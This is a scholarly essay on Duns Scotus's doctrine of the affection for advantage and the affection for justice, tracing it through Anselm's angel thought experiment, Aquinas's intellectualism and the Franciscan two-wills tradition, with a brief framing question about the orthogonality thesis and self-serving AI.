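# Duns Scotus on the two affections of the will, and what they imply about intelligent agents with bad aims

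## Intellect, will and the view that Scotus opposed

John Duns Scotus was a Franciscan friar who taught philosophy and theology at Oxford, Paris and Cologne and died in 1308. He held that the will, the power by which a person chooses, has two inclinations, one towards the agent's own advantage and one towards justice, and that it can decline to follow what the intellect judges best. Both claims went against the account of choice that Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) had given a generation earlier. Hagedorn (2018), in *Thomas Aquinas through the 1350s*, ranks the two men as the premier ethical theorists of their period, and Scotus's aims are hard to understand without knowing what Aquinas thought.

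### Life and works

"Scotus" means the Scot, and Duns is the village near the English border from which he came. Historians traditionally dated his birth to 1265 or 1266 because he became a priest on 17 March 1291 and they assumed he was then 25, the minimum age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* gives 1263 or 1264 as more likely, following Stephen Dumont's study of the ordination records. Scotus studied theology at Oxford in the 1290s, lectured there, and moved to Paris in 1302. His first year of lecturing in Paris was cut short in June 1303, when agents of King Philip IV, who was in a bitter dispute with Pope Boniface VIII, went through the Franciscan house to find out which side each friar supported. Scotus supported the pope and had three days to leave France. He returned for the academic year 1304–1305, became a master of theology, and moved to Cologne in 1307.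 He died there on 8 November 1308, in his early or middle forties, with much of his work unfinished.

To become a master of theology, a medieval scholar had to lecture on the *Sentences*, a twelfth-century textbook in which Peter Lombard had collected the opinions of the Church Fathers. Tobias Hoffmann notes in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* that these lectures discussed Lombard's themes, often with no connection to his text. Scotus's Oxford lectures of 1298–1299 are the *Lectura*. By June 1300 he had begun to expand them for publication as the *Ordinatio*. Most scholars regard it as his chief work, and he was still revising it when he died. His Paris lectures survive in student reports known as the *Reportatio*.

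So Scotus answered many questions three times, and his answers do not always agree. His longest discussion of the two inclinations comes at the same place in all three works (Book II, distinction 6, question 2, on the fall of the angels), but it changes from one version to the next. The works also cannot be put in a simple chronological order, since parts of the *Ordinatio* are probably later than the matching parts of the Paris reports. A fourth work, the *Questions on Aristotle's Metaphysics*, is similarly hard to date. Scotus seems to have started it early, but he wrote, or at least revised, Books VI to IX late. Book IX contains his comparison of the will with the powers of natural things.

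### A lost purse

Suppose a woman finds a purse in the street. It holds a month's rent and a card with the owner's name, and nobody has seen her pick it up. She is hungry, and there is a bakery on the corner.

In medieval usage, an appetite is any inclination towards something as good. Hunger stirred by the smell of bread is a sense appetite because it responds to what the senses present. A person who wants the rent paid because she understands what will happen otherwise has an intellective appetite (some translators write "rational" or "intellectual" appetite), which responds to what the intellect presents as good. The two kinds of desire can conflict. Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, give the example of a person with gluten intolerance who craves a beer but wants to avoid it because they know it is bad for them.

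The intellect is the power to understand and judge. The woman uses it to grasp that the money would cover her rent, that the purse belongs to somebody else, and that she ought to give it back. The last is a judgement about what to do, so "intellect" here covers much more than skill at finding means. The will is the power to choose, love or reject what the intellect presents. She uses it to choose whether to keep the purse or return it. Strictly speaking, the woman judges and chooses by means of these powers. Medieval writers agreed, but for convenience they wrote that the intellect judges and the will chooses.

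Scotus, Henry of Ghent and Aquinas disagreed about how distinct intellect and will are. The Gifford lecture *Scotus, Freedom and the Power of Intellect* places Scotus's position between the two he attributed to the others. He read Henry, a Paris master who died in 1293, as identifying intellect and will with each other and with the soul, and Aquinas as making them two different attributes of the soul. Scotus held that intellect and will are one thing in reality, since neither can exist without the other. But he also held that what it is to be a will forms no part of what it is to be an intellect, and that this difference exists whether or not anybody thinks of it. He called this a formal distinction. It allows him to hold that the will of one undivided soul is free and its intellect is not.

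Suppose the woman keeps the purse. Intellectualism is the view that the intellect's judgement chiefly explains free choice. She knew that people should return lost property, but an intellectualist will suspect that she was preoccupied with the rent when she chose, so keeping the money seemed best. On this view, her choice followed that judgement, so if the choice was bad, the judgement was either mistaken or failed to take into account something she knew.

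Voluntarism is the view that the will itself chiefly explains free choice. On a strong version, the woman may have judged clearly, up to the last moment, that she should return the purse, and kept it anyway. Voluntarists such as Henry of Ghent compared the intellect to a servant who walks ahead with a lamp, lighting the possible ways, and the will to the lord who decides which to take. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* describes the intellectualist view as making the intellect the lord and the will his lieutenant.

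Both labels come from historians and cover a wide range of views. (Writers also use "voluntarism" for a different view, that right and wrong depend on God's will, which is not meant here.) Scotus himself gave the intellect a substantial role. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus (1266–1308)*, he held that the will cannot choose anything the intellect is not thinking of or does not see as good in any way. The woman can choose to keep the purse because there is something good about having the money. The Gifford lecture goes further, applying the two labels to Scotus "in almost equal measure". That seems too generous to the intellectualist side, because on the point that matters most for the purse, Scotus denied that a judgement about what to do ever determines what the will does.

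Eudaimonism is the view that a person wills everything for the sake of their own happiness or as part of it. The name comes from Aristotle's word *eudaimonia*, which means flourishing, a life that goes well as a whole. Aristotle thought that rational purposes form a hierarchy with flourishing at the top. Suppose a woman returns a lost purse because that is the honest thing to do. On this view, she cares about honesty because it belongs to living well, and she needs no further reason to want to live well.

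This view need not be selfish. Eudaimonists counted justice as part of a fulfilled human life, or at least as a means to it, so a person who wants fulfilment has reason to be just even if she isn't hoping for a reward from the purse's owner. Scotus still found the view unsatisfactory. On the usual reading, he thought that she can want the purse returned because that is right, without her own fulfilment being part of her motive. The inclination to justice, which he called an affection, makes this possible.

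Eudaimonism and intellectualism do not have to go together. Augustine was a eudaimonist who also held that the will can choose what the intellect rejects. Aquinas accepted both eudaimonism and intellectualism, and Scotus opposed him on both.

### Aquinas on the will

Aquinas defines the will as intellective appetite. This definition implies what the will cannot help wanting and where it has a choice.

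Aquinas held that the will cannot help wanting happiness (*beatitudo*), by which he meant the complete good that leaves nothing further to desire. In *The Will*, a question of his *Summa theologiae*, he compares the will's hold on happiness to the intellect's hold on first principles. Just as nobody who understands the words can doubt that a whole is greater than its part, nobody can want to be wretched as such. He did not regard this as a loss of freedom, because coercion comes from outside and goes against a thing's inclination, whereas wanting happiness is the will's own inclination. Hoffmann and Michon explain that Aquinas worked with two senses of freedom. In the broad sense, an act is free if it comes from the agent's own will, even if the agent could not have willed otherwise. The narrow sense, which he called *liberum arbitrium*, requires a choice between alternatives, and he thought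 moral responsibility depended on it.

Freedom in the narrow sense applies to particular goods, not to happiness. The argument is in the article *Whether man chooses of necessity or freely?*, also from the *Summa*. The will can tend towards whatever reason can apprehend as good. Any particular good is good in some respect and lacking in another, so reason can present it as something to choose or to avoid. Reason can also present not acting as good. Only happiness cannot appear deficient in any respect, so a person wills it of necessity and chooses everything else freely. In the purse example, the woman can dwell on the rent, on the owner, or on the trouble of getting involved. If she dwells on the trouble, she may leave the purse on a wall and walk on.

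Aquinas thought that some particular goods are so closely tied to happiness that anyone who saw the connection with certainty would have to choose them. These are the goods by which a person holds fast to God. Nobody in this life sees the connection with certainty, so nobody is compelled to choose them. Those in heaven who see God directly do see it, and they cannot help loving him.

The will also has an active role. In his later writings, Aquinas distinguished between whether a person acts and what she wills when she does. The will moves itself and the intellect as to whether she acts, so it can start or stop her deliberation. The intellect moves the will as to what she wills, because it specifies what there is to want. If the woman cared more about her good name than about her rent, she would think about different features of the case and might well reach a different judgement.

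Aquinas also stated the objection that would trouble his successors. If one of two options appears better, how could anyone choose the other? He replied that when two options look equal, a person can always attend to some respect in which one of them is superior. This reply also seems to work when they look unequal. The woman who sees that returning the purse is better can think about the rent, and in that respect keeping it is better. But on this account she cannot keep the purse while her final judgement is still that she should return it. Scotus denied that her judgement has to change first.

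Early critics made a harsher charge, which Hoffmann and Michon call intellectual determinism. If judgements cause our choices, and we do not control our judgements, then we do not control our choices. Hoffmann and Michon defend Aquinas by arguing that practical reasoning never forces its conclusion. "I need the rent, this money would pay it, so I shall keep it" is fair reasoning until she adds that the owner may need the money too, and she is always free to add or change a premise. A reason for keeping the purse also need not be a reason for keeping it *rather than* returning it, so she can have good reasons on both sides and act on either. This defence is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, as they more or less concede. Aquinas hardly discussed this threat himself, so they extrapolate from his treatment of other threats to freedom, such as God's foreknowledge of what people will do. The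 defence would not have satisfied Scotus, because it still finds the source of freedom in how reason works. Aquinas held that freedom belongs to the will but is caused by reason, whereas Scotus, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, held that the will is free in its own right.

### Why theologians cared

Latin scholars began to absorb Aristotle's theory of action in the 1220s. This caused little alarm until the 1260s, when Aquinas and others began to follow him more systematically. Hoffmann writes that, on an Aristotelian theory, our choices necessarily follow our judgements of what is worth choosing, and a bad choice presupposes a faulty judgement. This worried some theologians for two reasons. People do not seem to control what strikes them as worth choosing, and sin is voluntary, whereas nobody misjudges on purpose. If the woman kept the purse because she misjudged, she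 seems to have made an error but done no wrong.

Aristotle had explained human wrongdoing by confusion, passion and bad upbringing, but none of these could explain why angels sinned. Christian teaching held that God made all the angels good and that some of them sinned in their first free choice. They had no bodies and so no passions to cloud their thinking, they were not ignorant, and they had had no time to acquire bad habits. The fault had to lie in the intellect, the will or the relation between them. Medieval writers therefore used the case much as philosophers now use thought experiments, to test a theory of choice without the usual explanations for wrongdoing. The subject was also sensitive for the Church, which condemned 219 philosophical propositions at Paris in 1277. More than a sixth of them were about angels, and several were intellectualist claims about the will.

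The same material raises two questions about artificial intelligence that Scotus did not ask. One is whether he anticipated the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be (a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake). The other is whether an angel that he borrowed from Anselm of Canterbury is a good model of a capable AI system that serves itself. The angel has an intellect and an inclination to its own advantage, but no inclination to justice.

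## Anselm's two wills and the angel given only one

Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109) invented this angel about two centuries before Scotus used it. It appears in *On the Fall of the Devil* (*De casu diaboli*), a dialogue between a teacher and a student that Anselm wrote at the abbey of Bec in Normandy. The dialogue starts from Saint Paul's question: "What do you have that you did not receive?" If creatures have only what God gives them, the angels who stayed good did so with something God gave them. The others seem to have fallen because God did not give it to them, and in that case the fault would be his.

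As O'Neill (2016) explains in *aequales angelis sunt*, Anselm held that all the angels began as equals and that all of them lacked some further good. O'Neill thinks nobody can tell what this good was. Some angels valued it above what they had, reached for it and fell. The rest did not reach for it, and God then gave it to them as a reward. So the fallen angels wanted something they could have had by waiting. Since the angels began as equals, Anselm could not explain the fall by making the fallen angels an inferior kind, and the difference between the two groups has to lie in how they willed. He needed to explain how a creature that receives everything from God can will something that counts as its own doing.

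### Building the angel

The teacher asks the student to imagine that God makes an angel one part at a time. At the first stage it has the power to will but no inclination towards anything. Haratine, in *How Anselm Separates Morality from Happiness*, reconstructs the argument that this angel could never begin to will. To bring about its first act of will, it would have to will that act, which would take an earlier act of will, and so on without end. So God must give it an inclination before it can will anything.

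God gives the angel a will for happiness. (In this dialogue Anselm uses "will" for an inclination as well as for the power that has it.) By happiness he means here the well-being that everyone wants, including the unjust, and he connects it with what he calls the advantageous. The angel now wills things only for the sake of its happiness. On Haratine's reading, it can still refuse something pleasant if refusing serves its happiness, just as a person who has just eaten may turn down a bagel because she will feel better without it. Tomas Ekenberg, another interpreter of Anselm, has argued against this reading.

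In chapter 13 Anselm argues that the angel would want as much happiness as it can conceive. If it understood that a greater happiness was possible and settled for less, some other desire would have to be holding it back, and it has none. Anselm concludes that it would want to be like God. If it could not have that, it would want lesser advantages, down to the lowest pleasures of animals. A sharper intellect would lead this angel to want more rather than restrain it, because the angel could conceive of greater happiness.

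Anselm does not condemn the angel for wanting to be like God, though Christian writers often described the Devil's sin that way. What the angel wills is unfitting, but its will is not unjust, because it could not help willing this. Nor would its will be just if it happened to want something fitting. Anselm compares its willing to other things that creatures do by nature. A horse grazes because of the nature God gave it, and the angel pursues happiness for the same reason. In the translation Brower gives in *Anselm on Ethics*, the angel's acts of will are "the work and gift of God", like its life or its senses. They do not start with the angel, so it deserves neither praise nor blame for them.

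### The angel with only a will for justice

Anselm then reverses the case. He defines justice as uprightness of will kept for its own sake. A will is upright when it wills what it ought to, and "for its own sake" concerns the motive. Someone who does the right thing for a bribe is not just, because her motive is the bribe.

Suppose that God gives the angel only a will for justice. The angel always wills what is fitting, but Anselm refuses to call it just, for the same reason as before. It has received only one will and can will nothing else, so its good conduct is no more its own than the other angel's pursuit of happiness. Anselm concludes that God must give the angel both wills. His second reason, in Brower's translation, is that nobody can or ought to be happy without willing to be happy and willing it justly, so an angel that did not want happiness at all could not have it.

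However, having two inclinations does not obviously make an agent free. Two magnets both pull on a compass needle placed between them, and it comes to rest where the forces balance. Brower argues that the agent can act on either will because the two can conflict. This seems to assume the power it is meant to explain, and Anselm supplies no mechanism. Late in the dialogue, the student asks for the cause of a choice. *Gradations of Volition in St. Anselm's Philosophical Psychology* quotes the teacher's answer as "Only because he wills." For Anselm, no other cause forces or attracts the will. The second inclination gives the angel an alternative, but Anselm does not explain the choice any further.

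In *On Freedom of Choice*, Anselm argued that freedom is the power to keep uprightness of will for its own sake. The ability to sin is no part of it, and a will that cannot fall away from uprightness is freer than one that can. Brower, following Sandra Visser and Thomas Williams, explains why the angel still needs a second will that could lead it astray by comparing creatures with God. God needs no conflict of wills because everything he does originates with him. Creatures' inclinations come from God, so keeping justice is their own doing only if they could have let it go. Anselm thought that once the good angels had kept justice, they could no longer sin, which by his definition made them freer.

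### What *On the Harmony* changes

Anselm returned to the two wills near the end of his life in *On the Harmony* (*De concordia*). The Logic Museum's *Authors/Anselm*, a list of his works, dates it to 1107–1108, at least fifteen years after the dialogue. There he says that "will" can mean the power by which a person wills, a standing inclination of that power, or a particular act of willing. A just person who is asleep performs no act of will but still has the inclination to justice. *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?* (2017) points out that *On the Harmony* is also the first work in which Anselm calls the inclinations *affectiones*, "affections", the word Scotus would use.

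The later work deals with human beings in particular. Nobody can lose the affection for advantage, but the affection for justice is a gift that a creature can lose and cannot recover unaided. Anselm held that humanity lost it in the fall of Adam. People without grace are therefore in much the same condition as the imaginary angel with only a will for happiness, and they do everything for the sake of happiness. In Haratine's account of Anselm, they get no moral credit even for giving to the poor, because they do not act from a will for justice.

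Anselm did not excuse fallen people as he excused the angel. He thought injustice was the absence of justice in someone who ought to have it, just as a stone that cannot see is not blind because it was never meant to see. The angel lacks justice because God has not yet given it any, but fallen people lack it because humanity had it and threw it away. They still know what is right and have the power to hold on to justice if God restores it, just as a person in a dark room still has the power of sight. So Anselm already describes an agent who understands justice but has no inclination towards it.

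### Is justice a separate end?

Anselm's two wills seem to offer an alternative to eudaimonism, though some readers disagree. If the will for justice is an inclination towards something other than happiness, Anselm rejected eudaimonism well before Scotus did. If it only keeps the desire for happiness within bounds, happiness remains the only thing anyone pursues for its own sake. Much of the dispute concerns two passages in *On the Fall of the Devil*.

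In chapter 12 Anselm writes that nobody wills anything "unless he regards it as advantageous for himself in some way", which is a very plain statement of eudaimonism. Haratine, who thinks that Anselm rejected eudaimonism, replies that the angel has only the will for happiness at this point, so the remark need not cover agents who also have the will for justice. He adds that Anselm calls the will for happiness natural and treats the will for justice as a gift, and concludes that Anselm means nobody *naturally* wills anything else. Neither reply is quite convincing. Anselm has just remarked that not everyone wills justice, so he is talking about people in general, and "naturally" is Haratine's addition. Brower, who also thinks that Anselm rejected eudaimonism, admits that the sentence is puzzling. He suggests that Anselm may mean only that nobody considers a course of action unless it looks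 advantageous in some way, and that they may then choose it because it is right.

The other passage comes from chapter 14, where Anselm writes that the added justice "tempers" the will for happiness and cuts off its excess. Katherin Rogers takes this to mean that a just angel wills happiness in a just way and has no second end. Haratine replies that he wants both chocolate and health, and his desire for health limits how much chocolate he eats. It does not follow that health is merely a limit on chocolate. One inclination can restrain another and still have its own object, so the passage fits both readings.

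The angel with only a will for justice is much better evidence that justice is a separate end. According to Haratine, Rogers concedes that such an angel would prove this, because it would have something other than happiness to pursue. But she denies that Anselm ever describes one, and thinks that in chapter 14 he is adding justice to the angel he has already introduced. The chapter's title, however, describes the case in which the angel has received *only* the will for uprightness, and in the first sentence Anselm supposes that the angel can will only what is fitting. Haratine is right that Anselm describes such an angel, and Rogers's reading is hard to reconcile with the Latin.

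Rogers and Ekenberg also argue that justice is good for whoever has it, so wanting justice is a way of wanting a benefit. The woman who found the purse, for example, may sleep better if she returns it because that is right, and peace of mind is a benefit. Haratine replies that this confuses an act's results with the person's aim. The woman may sleep better even if that wasn't why she returned the purse.

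Anselm is more explicit in *On the Harmony*, where he writes that the will wills whatever it wills either for its usefulness or for its rightness. That would be odd if rightness were a kind of usefulness. In chapter 13 of the dialogue, he also says that someone who wills a thing for the sake of happiness wills only happiness. Brower points out what follows for the love of God. Anselm thought that rational creatures exist to love God for his own sake, and if they loved him for the sake of happiness, they would really be loving happiness. This is strong evidence that Anselm was not a eudaimonist, although the sentence in chapter 12 remains awkward for that reading. He also believed that God rewards those who persevere in loving him, so a just person may have to give up an advantage but will not be less happy for it in the end.

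### From Anselm to the Franciscans

Scotus credited the two affections to Anselm, and most scholars have accepted this, although Peter King has argued that Scotus rejects Anselm's theory. Schumacher (2024), in *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition*, argues that the doctrine came to Scotus from his own order. She finds that Franciscans in Paris held a similar theory more than sixty years before his Oxford lectures and attributed it to John of Damascus, a Greek theologian whose *On the Orthodox Faith* had recently become available in Latin.

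John of La Rochelle set out the theory in a treatise on the powers of the soul (about 1232) and again in his *Summa de anima* (about 1236). The account of the will in the *Summa Halensis* (1236–1245) is based on the *Summa de anima*. Schumacher calls the *Summa Halensis* the founding text of the Franciscan intellectual tradition. It is named after Alexander of Hales, the master of the Franciscan school in Paris, though John probably wrote two of its volumes.

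John of La Rochelle used two of the Damascene's Greek terms, *thelesis* and *boulesis*, to name two wills. The first is a natural will for goods that people cannot help wanting, such as staying alive and understanding things. The second is a rational will that has no fixed object except God. It can choose freely among other goods and overrule the natural will when natural desire goes wrong. Alexander's view was even closer to Scotus's. He held that free choice belongs chiefly to the will and is a choice between opposites, such as doing a thing and not doing it.

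For John of Damascus, however, *thelesis* was already rational. It was the simple power of willing, and *boulesis* was the same power directed at a definite end, such as becoming king. According to Schumacher, the Franciscans added a second level of will above the one their authorities had regarded as rational. Scotus inherited this arrangement and was the first to attach Anselm's name to it. Schumacher argues that Anselm himself followed Augustine. He saw the two wills as aspects of a single will that people have to bring into harmony, and free willing as putting greater goods before lesser ones.

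Schumacher makes a good case that Scotus did not have to get the idea of a two-level will from Anselm. But her evidence that he got it from these Franciscans is mostly an imperfect resemblance. John of La Rochelle's natural will includes an inborn desire for God as the supreme good, which fits badly with a natural inclination that seeks only the agent's own advantage. She also reports nothing in these writers like the angel that God builds in stages, which Scotus took from *On the Fall of the Devil* and reworked. If Haratine and Brower are right that Anselm treats justice as a separate end, he is closer to Scotus than she allows. Her case is stronger on freedom, which Anselm defined as the power to keep justice and which Alexander of Hales, before Scotus, had made into a power to choose between opposites.

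## The two affections as Scotus defines them

In Anselm's dialogue, the affection for justice gives the angel an alternative to pursuing happiness. In Scotus's account, it instead enables the will to hold back when the affection for advantage inclines the will towards something.

Scotus worked this out in Book II, distinction 6, question 2 of the *Ordinatio*, where he asks whether the first angel to sin was, strictly speaking, guilty of pride. To answer, he had to say what the angel wanted. The obvious candidate was its own happiness, but God made angels to be happy, so Scotus also had to explain how wanting happiness could be wrong.

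### The two definitions

The affection for advantage (*affectio commodi*) is the will's inclination to the agent's own happiness and perfection. *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus*, a University of Ottawa thesis on this question of the *Ordinatio*, describes it as an inclination to love a thing as suitable to oneself. It is broader than the word "advantage" suggests, since it includes the desire for money and health but also, as Schumacher notes, for things only an intellect can appreciate, such as knowledge. It even includes the desire for heaven, if a person wants to see God because that would make her perfectly happy.

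So the affection for advantage is not a vice. Scotus thought that every nature tends towards its own perfection, and a creature with an intellect can also think about what would perfect it. The affection also differs from bodily craving. In the case of the woman who found the purse, it includes her wish to keep her home but not her hunger.

The affection for justice (*affectio iustitiae*) is the will's inclination to what is good or right for its own sake. If the woman wants the owner to have his purse back because it is his, whether or not she gains by it, she wants this out of the affection for justice. Scotus's "justice" includes loving God for what he is, as well as fair dealing between people.

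In distinction 6, however, Scotus mostly describes the affection for justice by its effect on the affection for advantage. The affection for advantage inclines the will towards advantage as strongly as possible, and the affection for justice moderates it so that the will does not have to follow this inclination when it acts. Scotus says the free will can restrain itself, using the verb *refrenare*, which comes from the Latin for a bridle. Because the affection for justice restrains the first inclination rather than pulling the will in another direction, this account answers the objection that two inclinations no more make an agent free than two magnets free a compass needle.

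### What moderating involves

According to Scotus, the will can depart from its inclination in "the substance of the act" or in its intensity. The substance of the act is the act itself, so the woman can think about the rent, feel drawn to the money and still make no choice to take it. Intensity is how strongly she wills something, so she can also want the money less than the inclination prompts her to. Scotus thought that she controls what she wills in response to the inclination, but he did not think she could stop her own advantage from attracting her.

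This also explains why Scotus did not blame the inclination, even though it always pushes for the most. It works as God made it and cannot push any less. Only something in the will's power can be a fault, and only the will's own act is in its power.

The Ottawa thesis argues that people cannot go on choosing for long without the affection for advantage, so a moral life depends on keeping it in order. It also finds that Scotus is inconsistent, because he implies when discussing the affections that nobody ever acts morally from self-interest alone, but his discussion of natural law seems to require selfless motives only in certain circumstances, such as friendship. If that is right, the doctrine of the two affections is more demanding than other parts of his ethics, and he did not reconcile them.

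Scotus says that a free will is "bound" to moderate its appetite for happiness. He must mean that it is obliged to, since angels and people often fail. The affection for justice enables them to moderate this appetite, but they still have to use that ability. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.2*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher John Hare, traces the obligation to God's will, which requires the affection for justice to moderate the affection for advantage. In the Paris version, Scotus adds that neither affection is the rule for the other, because God's will is the rule for both.

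He then lists three ways a will that can moderate itself may still want its own happiness immoderately. He means the happiness of heaven, but everyday cases have the same structure.

The first is intensity, when someone wants happiness more strongly than is fitting. A doctor is right to care about her own health, but she cares too much if she refuses to enter the room of any patient with an infection.

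The second is haste. A son who will inherit his father's farm does nothing wrong in looking forward to owning it, but he wants it too soon if he wants it while his father is alive and working it.

The third concerns the means to happiness, or in Scotus's terms its cause. His own example is wanting happiness without having earned it. A student who wants to become a qualified surgeon without doing the training makes the same mistake.

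In all three cases the person wants something good, and may well be entitled to it eventually, but wants it in the wrong way. A person can have one of these faults without the others. The son, for example, may want the farm only mildly and still want it too soon. Scotus says there may be other ways of going wrong that he does not need to discuss, so the list is not meant to be complete.

### The angel without the affection for justice

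Scotus shows what the affection for justice contributes by borrowing Anselm's example of an angel inclined only to its own happiness. He treats this angel as a fiction.

This hypothetical angel has a sound intellect, which presents various goods and ranks them. Its appetite then responds to the intellect as a sense appetite responds to the senses. Scotus compares it with sight. In medieval psychology, each sense has an inclination to the objects that suit it, and the inclination that goes with sight is to the best thing in view, without any decision. A *merely* intellective appetite would likewise go to the best thing the intellect presented, with all its strength.

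The angel therefore could not refrain from wanting its own happiness, and it could not moderate that desire because it would have nothing to restrain the inclination. Scotus concludes that it could not sin. Its desire for happiness would be immoderate in an ordinary angel, but he agrees with Anselm that an agent is not to blame for what it could not help. In the Paris version he says such an appetite would be no freer than a sense appetite.

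"The best thing" here must mean the best thing *for the angel*, because Scotus says the angel cannot help wanting its own advantage. His comparison with sight supports this reading, since sight is inclined to whatever suits sight. If the phrase meant the best thing there is, the angel would have to love God above everything else and would seem saintly.

An angel without the affection for justice could still wait a thousand years for something worth having, because its intellect would rank the later good higher. But it could not judge that something was most to its advantage and then hold back, because its appetite would be bound to its intellect's judgement. Its desires would change when its judgement changed, and only then, so intellectualism would be the correct theory of this angel.

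The angel could presumably still understand justice and judge that an action was right, because Scotus removes an inclination of the will and leaves the intellect as it was. But it would act on that judgement only if the right action also seemed the most advantageous. Scotus does not develop this point in distinction 6, but it follows from how he sets up the case.

Aquinas defines the will as an intellective appetite. For Scotus, the hypothetical angel has only that, so the definition leaves out what makes the will free. Aquinas would have replied that reason can always find something lacking in a particular good. This reply works only if reason can reach more than one verdict. Scotus thought the intellect is a natural power, which must act in one way when the conditions are met, so an appetite that has to follow the intellect has no more alternatives than the intellect does.

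González Ginocchio and Lecón (2022), in *Praxis, libertad y afecciones*, write that if people necessarily willed their final end, moral life would consist of deducing the steps from their present situation to that end. The will would have no freedom of its own and would only reflect how clearly the intellect had connected the steps. Two people who reasoned equally well from the same information would live equally well. Scotus thought this was plainly false of human beings, and even more so of angels.

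### Innate justice

On this account, an agent who lost the affection for justice could no longer sin. Scotus therefore could not easily accept Anselm's claim that humanity lost this affection in the fall of Adam, because it would imply that fallen human beings are as blameless as the hypothetical angel.

He avoided this by distinguishing three kinds of justice. Infused justice is the grace that God gives, and a person loses it by committing a mortal sin. Acquired justice is the moral virtue that people build up by acting justly. Innate justice is the affection for justice, which belongs to the will from the start and which Scotus identifies with the will's freedom. He suggests that when Anselm wrote of creatures losing justice, he often meant the infused kind. This is a generous way to disagree with an authority, and González Ginocchio and Lecón compare it with how Scotus reworked Anselm's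 argument for the existence of God and called the result a "colouring" of the original.

Scotus thought that acquired virtues, unlike the innate affection, come from free acts, which leave behind a disposition to act in the same way again. If the woman has returned lost property several times before, she will return the purse more easily, with less delay and more pleasure. But the disposition only inclines her, so she can still keep the purse, just as someone with a long record of theft can still give it back. González Ginocchio and Lecón conclude that virtue has a limited role in Scotus's ethics. It improves how a person acts, but it does not determine whether a particular act is good, which depends on whether the act conforms to right reason.

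Theologians also spoke of original justice, which is different from the affection for justice. Dezza (2020), in *John Duns Scotus on Human Beings in the State of Innocence*, describes it as a gift that human beings had before the first sin and that kept the powers of the soul in harmony. Humanity lost this harmony, so people now struggle to moderate their passions, though the will is still able to do so.

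So the thief who has no grace, virtue or inner harmony still has the affection for justice, which is why Scotus can blame him. The same is true of the fallen angels. Unlike the hypothetical angel, they have this affection, but they did not use it as they should have.

According to Moral Apologetics' summary of Hare, human beings are born wrongly ranking advantage above justice, and only God's help can reverse the ranking. This is in slight tension with the claim that everybody can moderate their desires. Perhaps a person can restrain a particular desire without God's help but cannot change the priorities that keep producing new ones. Ranking advantage above justice requires having both affections, so sinners must still have the affection for justice.

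### From the Oxford lectures to the Paris lectures

Scotus discussed the hypothetical angel in all three of his treatments of distinction 6. Peter King compared them and found that Scotus first used Anselm's theory, then revised it, and finally rejected it, although he kept some of Anselm's terms throughout.

In the *Lectura*, the affections still look much as they do in Anselm. The will has two inclinations, and the difference between them helps to explain how an angel's desire for happiness could go wrong. In the *Ordinatio*, Scotus says the inclinations are "nothing other than the same will", considered in one case as an intellective appetite and in the other as free. The affection for advantage is the will as an appetite for what the intellect presents as good, and the affection for justice is the same will as able to hold back.

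In the *Reportatio*, Scotus says that the two affections are not distinct from the will or additions to it. He compares the affection for justice to a specific difference, the part of an Aristotelian definition that distinguishes one kind of thing from others in the same class. In the definition of a human being as a rational animal, "rational" is the difference. A human being is not first an animal and then made rational. Likewise, freedom makes the will the kind of intellective appetite it is, and is not an interest in justice that God attached to an already complete appetite.

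This comparison changes Anselm's thought experiment, in which the angel could receive a will for justice later and remain the same angel with the same power of willing. If the affection for justice is a specific difference, the hypothetical angel has a different kind of appetite, not an ordinary will with a part missing, just as an animal without reason is a different kind of thing from a human being. The comparison also explains why sinners keep the affection, since they could not lose it and still have a will. And it seems to rule out Anselm's other angel, the one with only a will for justice, because a specific difference has to belong to some kind of thing, as "rational" does in "rational animal".

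It is uncertain whether Scotus's view developed steadily, because the three works overlap in date and the wording of the *Reportatio* may not be his own. The order is still plausible for this question, which is in Book II, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists only Book IV of the *Ordinatio*, and perhaps Book III, as probably later than the matching Paris reports. The word "rejection" also overstates the last step, since Scotus had already identified both affections with the will in the *Ordinatio* and in Paris mainly found a better way to explain how.

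### What kind of thing the affections are

Some interpreters treat the affections as two real inclinations from which different acts arise. John Hare writes in *Scotus on Morality and Nature* (2000) that the human will has two basic affections and that every act of will stems from one or the other. The *Ordinatio* contains good evidence for this reading. Scotus argues there that the first sinful desire must have come from the affection for advantage, because no sin comes from the affection for justice and every act the will produces accords with one affection or the other. The argument would fail if acts did not fall into two groups according to affection. Scotus attributes the premise about the two sources to Anselm, but he relies on it himself.

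King emphasises the passage that identifies both affections with the same will. Ian Drummond, whom González Ginocchio and Lecón quote, summarises King as saying that Scotus turns the affections into a way of thinking about how the will can be both an appetite and a free power. González Ginocchio and Lecón agree that there is no real distinction between the two affections. In their view, the affection for advantage is the will's openness to the good in general, and the affection for justice is the freedom with which it is open. They deny that the will first seeks advantages and only afterwards, as a free power, seeks what is good in itself.

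In the *Ordinatio* Scotus says that he is distinguishing the two aspects *ex natura rei*, from the nature of the thing, so the distinction is still more than a manner of speaking. It seems similar to the formal distinction he drew between intellect and will.

Sin is the harder problem for King's reading. If the affection for justice is simply the will's freedom, every free act, including sin, seems to come from it. Yet Scotus says that no sin does. The best solution is probably to separate what makes an act free from what the agent aims at. The woman who keeps the purse seeks her own advantage, so her act accords with the affection for advantage. She keeps it freely because she could have refrained, an ability she has because of the affection for justice.

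Cruz González-Ayesta has questioned a related assumption, held by many scholars, that the "natural will" Scotus sometimes speaks of is the affection for advantage. She describes this as the standard view. In his Paris lectures, Scotus explains that the natural will is the will's inclination to its own perfection, of the sort that every nature has, and he contrasts it with free willing. Some texts support the standard view. Schumacher cites a list by Thomas Williams that includes a passage elsewhere in the *Ordinatio* where Scotus says that intellective appetite acts in the manner of nature and identifies it with the affection for advantage.

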